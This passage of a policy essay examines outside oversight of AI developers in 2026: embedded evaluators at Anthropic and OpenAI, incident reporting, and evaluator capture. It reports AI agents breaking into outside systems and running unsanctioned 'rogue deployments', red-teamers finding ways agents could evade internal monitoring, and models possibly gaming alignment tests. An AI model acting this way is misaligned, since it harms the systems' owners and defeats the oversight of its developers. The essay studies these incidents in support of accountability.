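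A simpler explanation for most of the American cases is that the government restricts what others can do with AI and resists restrictions on what it can do itself. It wanted tighter limits on Fable 5 and on cryptographic research, and looser ones on surveillance and weapons. If this is right, state power is a useful check on accidents and on misuse by outsiders, but protection against abuse by the state has to come from courts, Congress and the companies' own refusals.

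Other developers' contracts with the Pentagon would be the best evidence. If they contain the two limits that Anthropic insisted on, the department's objection was to Anthropic in particular. If rivals quietly gave those limits up, the punishment worked, and safety limits last only as long as the government tolerates them. A congressional committee could read the contracts in private and publish only whether they contain the limits.

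Records of the model reviews would help too. Each entry would need the dates of submission and decision, the reason for the decision, and whether the developer was in a dispute with the government or had recently done it a favour. If similar models waited about the same time regardless of who made them, the NSA would look like a regulator, though one that needs a law behind it. If companies in favour got through in two weeks while Anthropic waited two months, the reviews would be a way to reward friends. Blocking a model that the armed forces wanted would also be evidence that the NSA was acting as a regulator, because a reviewer acting only for the state's convenience would approve it.

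## Whether outsiders can check the developers

The NSA's reviews of unreleased models are secret, so they don't help the public judge a developer. Independent evaluators could help, and in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let some work inside the company, after AI agents broke into outside systems that summer.

### What an evaluator needs

Evaluators need access to the right systems, the expertise to understand what they find, an income that doesn't depend on the company, and the freedom to publish. Somebody must also have the power to act on what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists much the same requirements, except the last. It compares evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent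 chez Anthropic*. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can punish the bank, while METR, the nonprofit that Anthropic chose, can only publish its findings.

Early access matters because a model can do harm long before its release. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but until recently most outside tests took place shortly before a launch. Apollo Research, a lab that studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone.

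Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that even experts have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that a model with good scores on alignment tests may simply have learned to game them. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, wants companies to make their evidence about risk public, because an evaluator's private verdict gives other researchers nothing to check.

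### Who noticed the break-ins

The incidents of 2026 show the limits of relying on companies to find and report their own failures. The break-in at Australia's Medicare website happened in June. OpenAI discovered it about two months later and told the Australian government about a month after that. According to Görgen, days after telling the government, OpenAI published its own reporting rules with a list of incidents that omitted this one. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public later in September.

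In the middle of the year, OpenAI's agents also got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI didn't notice the intrusions. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found them, and OpenAI confirmed them in late September. Transluce did not yet have any special access to OpenAI, so outsiders can sometimes catch a failure from the traces it leaves on the internet. An agent that did its damage entirely inside the company would leave no such traces.

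The public learned of the Hugging Face attack much faster, because OpenAI disclosed it in July, the month it happened. That is only modest evidence of openness, since Hugging Face could have announced the attack itself. Görgen cites a *New York Times* report that some OpenAI employees had warned management of the underlying weakness months earlier, saying that nobody was monitoring the new models adequately during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

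OpenAI admitted another intrusion on 20 September, weeks after it had announced new safeguards. By the end of the month it had paused training new models, according to The Insider's Russian article *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*. In November California sued the company, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That figure is an allegation in a lawsuit and may include many trivial cases, but if it is roughly right, the public has heard about only a small fraction of the incidents.

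Companies also get to explain their own incidents first. After Claude models broke into outside systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later walked that back, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Legislators without their own evaluator had little means of checking the first explanation.

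When OpenAI did invite outsiders to investigate the Hugging Face attack, it gave them very little time. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit had two days on site, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between them. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI.)

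### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model designs remain off limits. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work with its rivals could leak the designs, though it says it will generally try to share them when a risk assessment requires it.

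METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers published, so these terms are better than the ones the companies had wanted.

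Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish.

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees (METR). However, developers give it a significant amount of free credits to run their models. If a developer stopped providing them, METR's research would be harder, but it could still pay its staff. This puts it in a much better position than an auditor whose client pays the whole fee.

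### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. The agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers | OpenAI approves in advance which employees they may question |
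| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and later tests its monitoring again | Covers one training run, with access still to be agreed |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

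OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Apollo says OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. An engineer's account of a skipped test would therefore stay private if no document recorded it and OpenAI declined to confirm it, though Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined.

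Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually frank about its terms, and says that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests it made and which OpenAI refused. The most serious restriction is the ban on publishing results about internal models, since the break-ins came from agents that OpenAI itself was using or testing.

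Goodfire hardly counts as an outside check. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks much like contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

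Rein and Kaufman (2026) report in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that in three weeks of testing they found several ways agents could have avoided the company's internal monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI says it has since patched every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the testers haven't verified this.

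David Rein of METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, could read OpenAI's internal code and interview about a dozen of its technical staff. In return they published only a summary of their 61-page report, gave OpenAI the right to redact it, and gave up the right to say what OpenAI had redacted. Transluce has much narrower access but can say more about what OpenAI withholds. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the only one that combines broad access with a right to object publicly.

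### What access has revealed

Outsiders' access has already revealed information the public would not otherwise have. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report expressed more uncertainty. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

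METR's report, published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic had commissioned the review before embedding METR's team. Five days after the report, Anthropic's stock market filing treated its threshold for AI-driven acceleration as reached, though the timing doesn't show that METR caused the change.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). He said the company withheld the details because explaining the speedup would help others go faster too. This is a fair reason to keep them from rivals, but a poor reason to keep them from a public authority.

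### Incident reports, whistleblowers and government testers

The law gives outsiders a few other ways to learn what happens inside a company. California's SB 53 sets deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents and also lets the public file reports. But the state keeps the reports confidential, and from 2027 it will publish only an anonymised annual summary. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office.

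SB 53 also forbids developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or to federal officials. It protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. That could exclude an engineer who came across a problem by chance, and many of the people who build the monitoring systems. The OpenAI employees who warned about inadequate monitoring would also have had to show that the danger was specific and substantial, which is hard to do before anything has gone wrong. Resigning, as Coxon did, needs no legal protection, but the employee loses their job and their access to the evidence.

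Government institutes have more expertise in weapons and hacking than most nonprofits. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test of a model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They got it to give "answers that should have been prevented", according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its testing programme is still voluntary. The institutes depend on the companies for access to models, though not for money.

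### Whether the evaluators are captured too

Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason not to annoy it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges notes that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

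The best evidence for this objection is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. METR let each company withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It attributed some of these choices to the need for good working relationships. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary caution, but avoiding comparisons does more harm because legislators and customers need to know which company is the most careless.

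METR has still published damaging criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence supported it. METR's dependence seems to have affected its choice of process and tone more than its willingness to disagree.

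The weakness of METR's assessment is that nobody has to respond to it. The February–March assessment, published in May, concluded that internal agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission, though not ones that would be hard to stop. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack differed somewhat from what METR had described, but the warning was close enough that a regulator with power over internal testing would have had good reason to ask OpenAI about its monitoring.

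A law could answer most of the objection by taking certain decisions away from the companies. It would give evaluators a right of access that developers couldn't withdraw after a critical report. A public body would assign evaluators to companies and pay the evaluators from a levy, so that no developer chose its own. Evaluators could interview staff in private, as METR has proposed, and send the unredacted report to an authority able to hold back a model. A judge who had read the full report could settle disputes between companies and evaluators over redactions.

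Money would not be the obstacle to outside evaluation. Assigning 30 evaluators to each of five developers, at $500,000 a year per evaluator, would cost $75 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the largest developers spend on data centres and chips.

Theft is a more serious problem, since companies fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Anthropic has a partial solution, in which METR researchers who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. A law could extend this rule and bar evaluators from joining a competitor for a year or two. It would be harder to stop the public body from becoming too friendly with the companies, or from sparing those the president favours. If it also had to give the reports to Congress, it could not suppress one so easily.

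Companies could adopt part of this without waiting for a law. Anthropic could give METR a fixed two-year term and promise to publish its reasons if it ended the arrangement early. OpenAI plans a fuller assessment with Transluce in early 2027 and could drop the ban on publishing results about internal models. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee of the foundation that oversees the company, is already due to receive Transluce's complete findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release. If Transluce finds a serious problem, the committee's response will show whether an outside finding can stop a launch.
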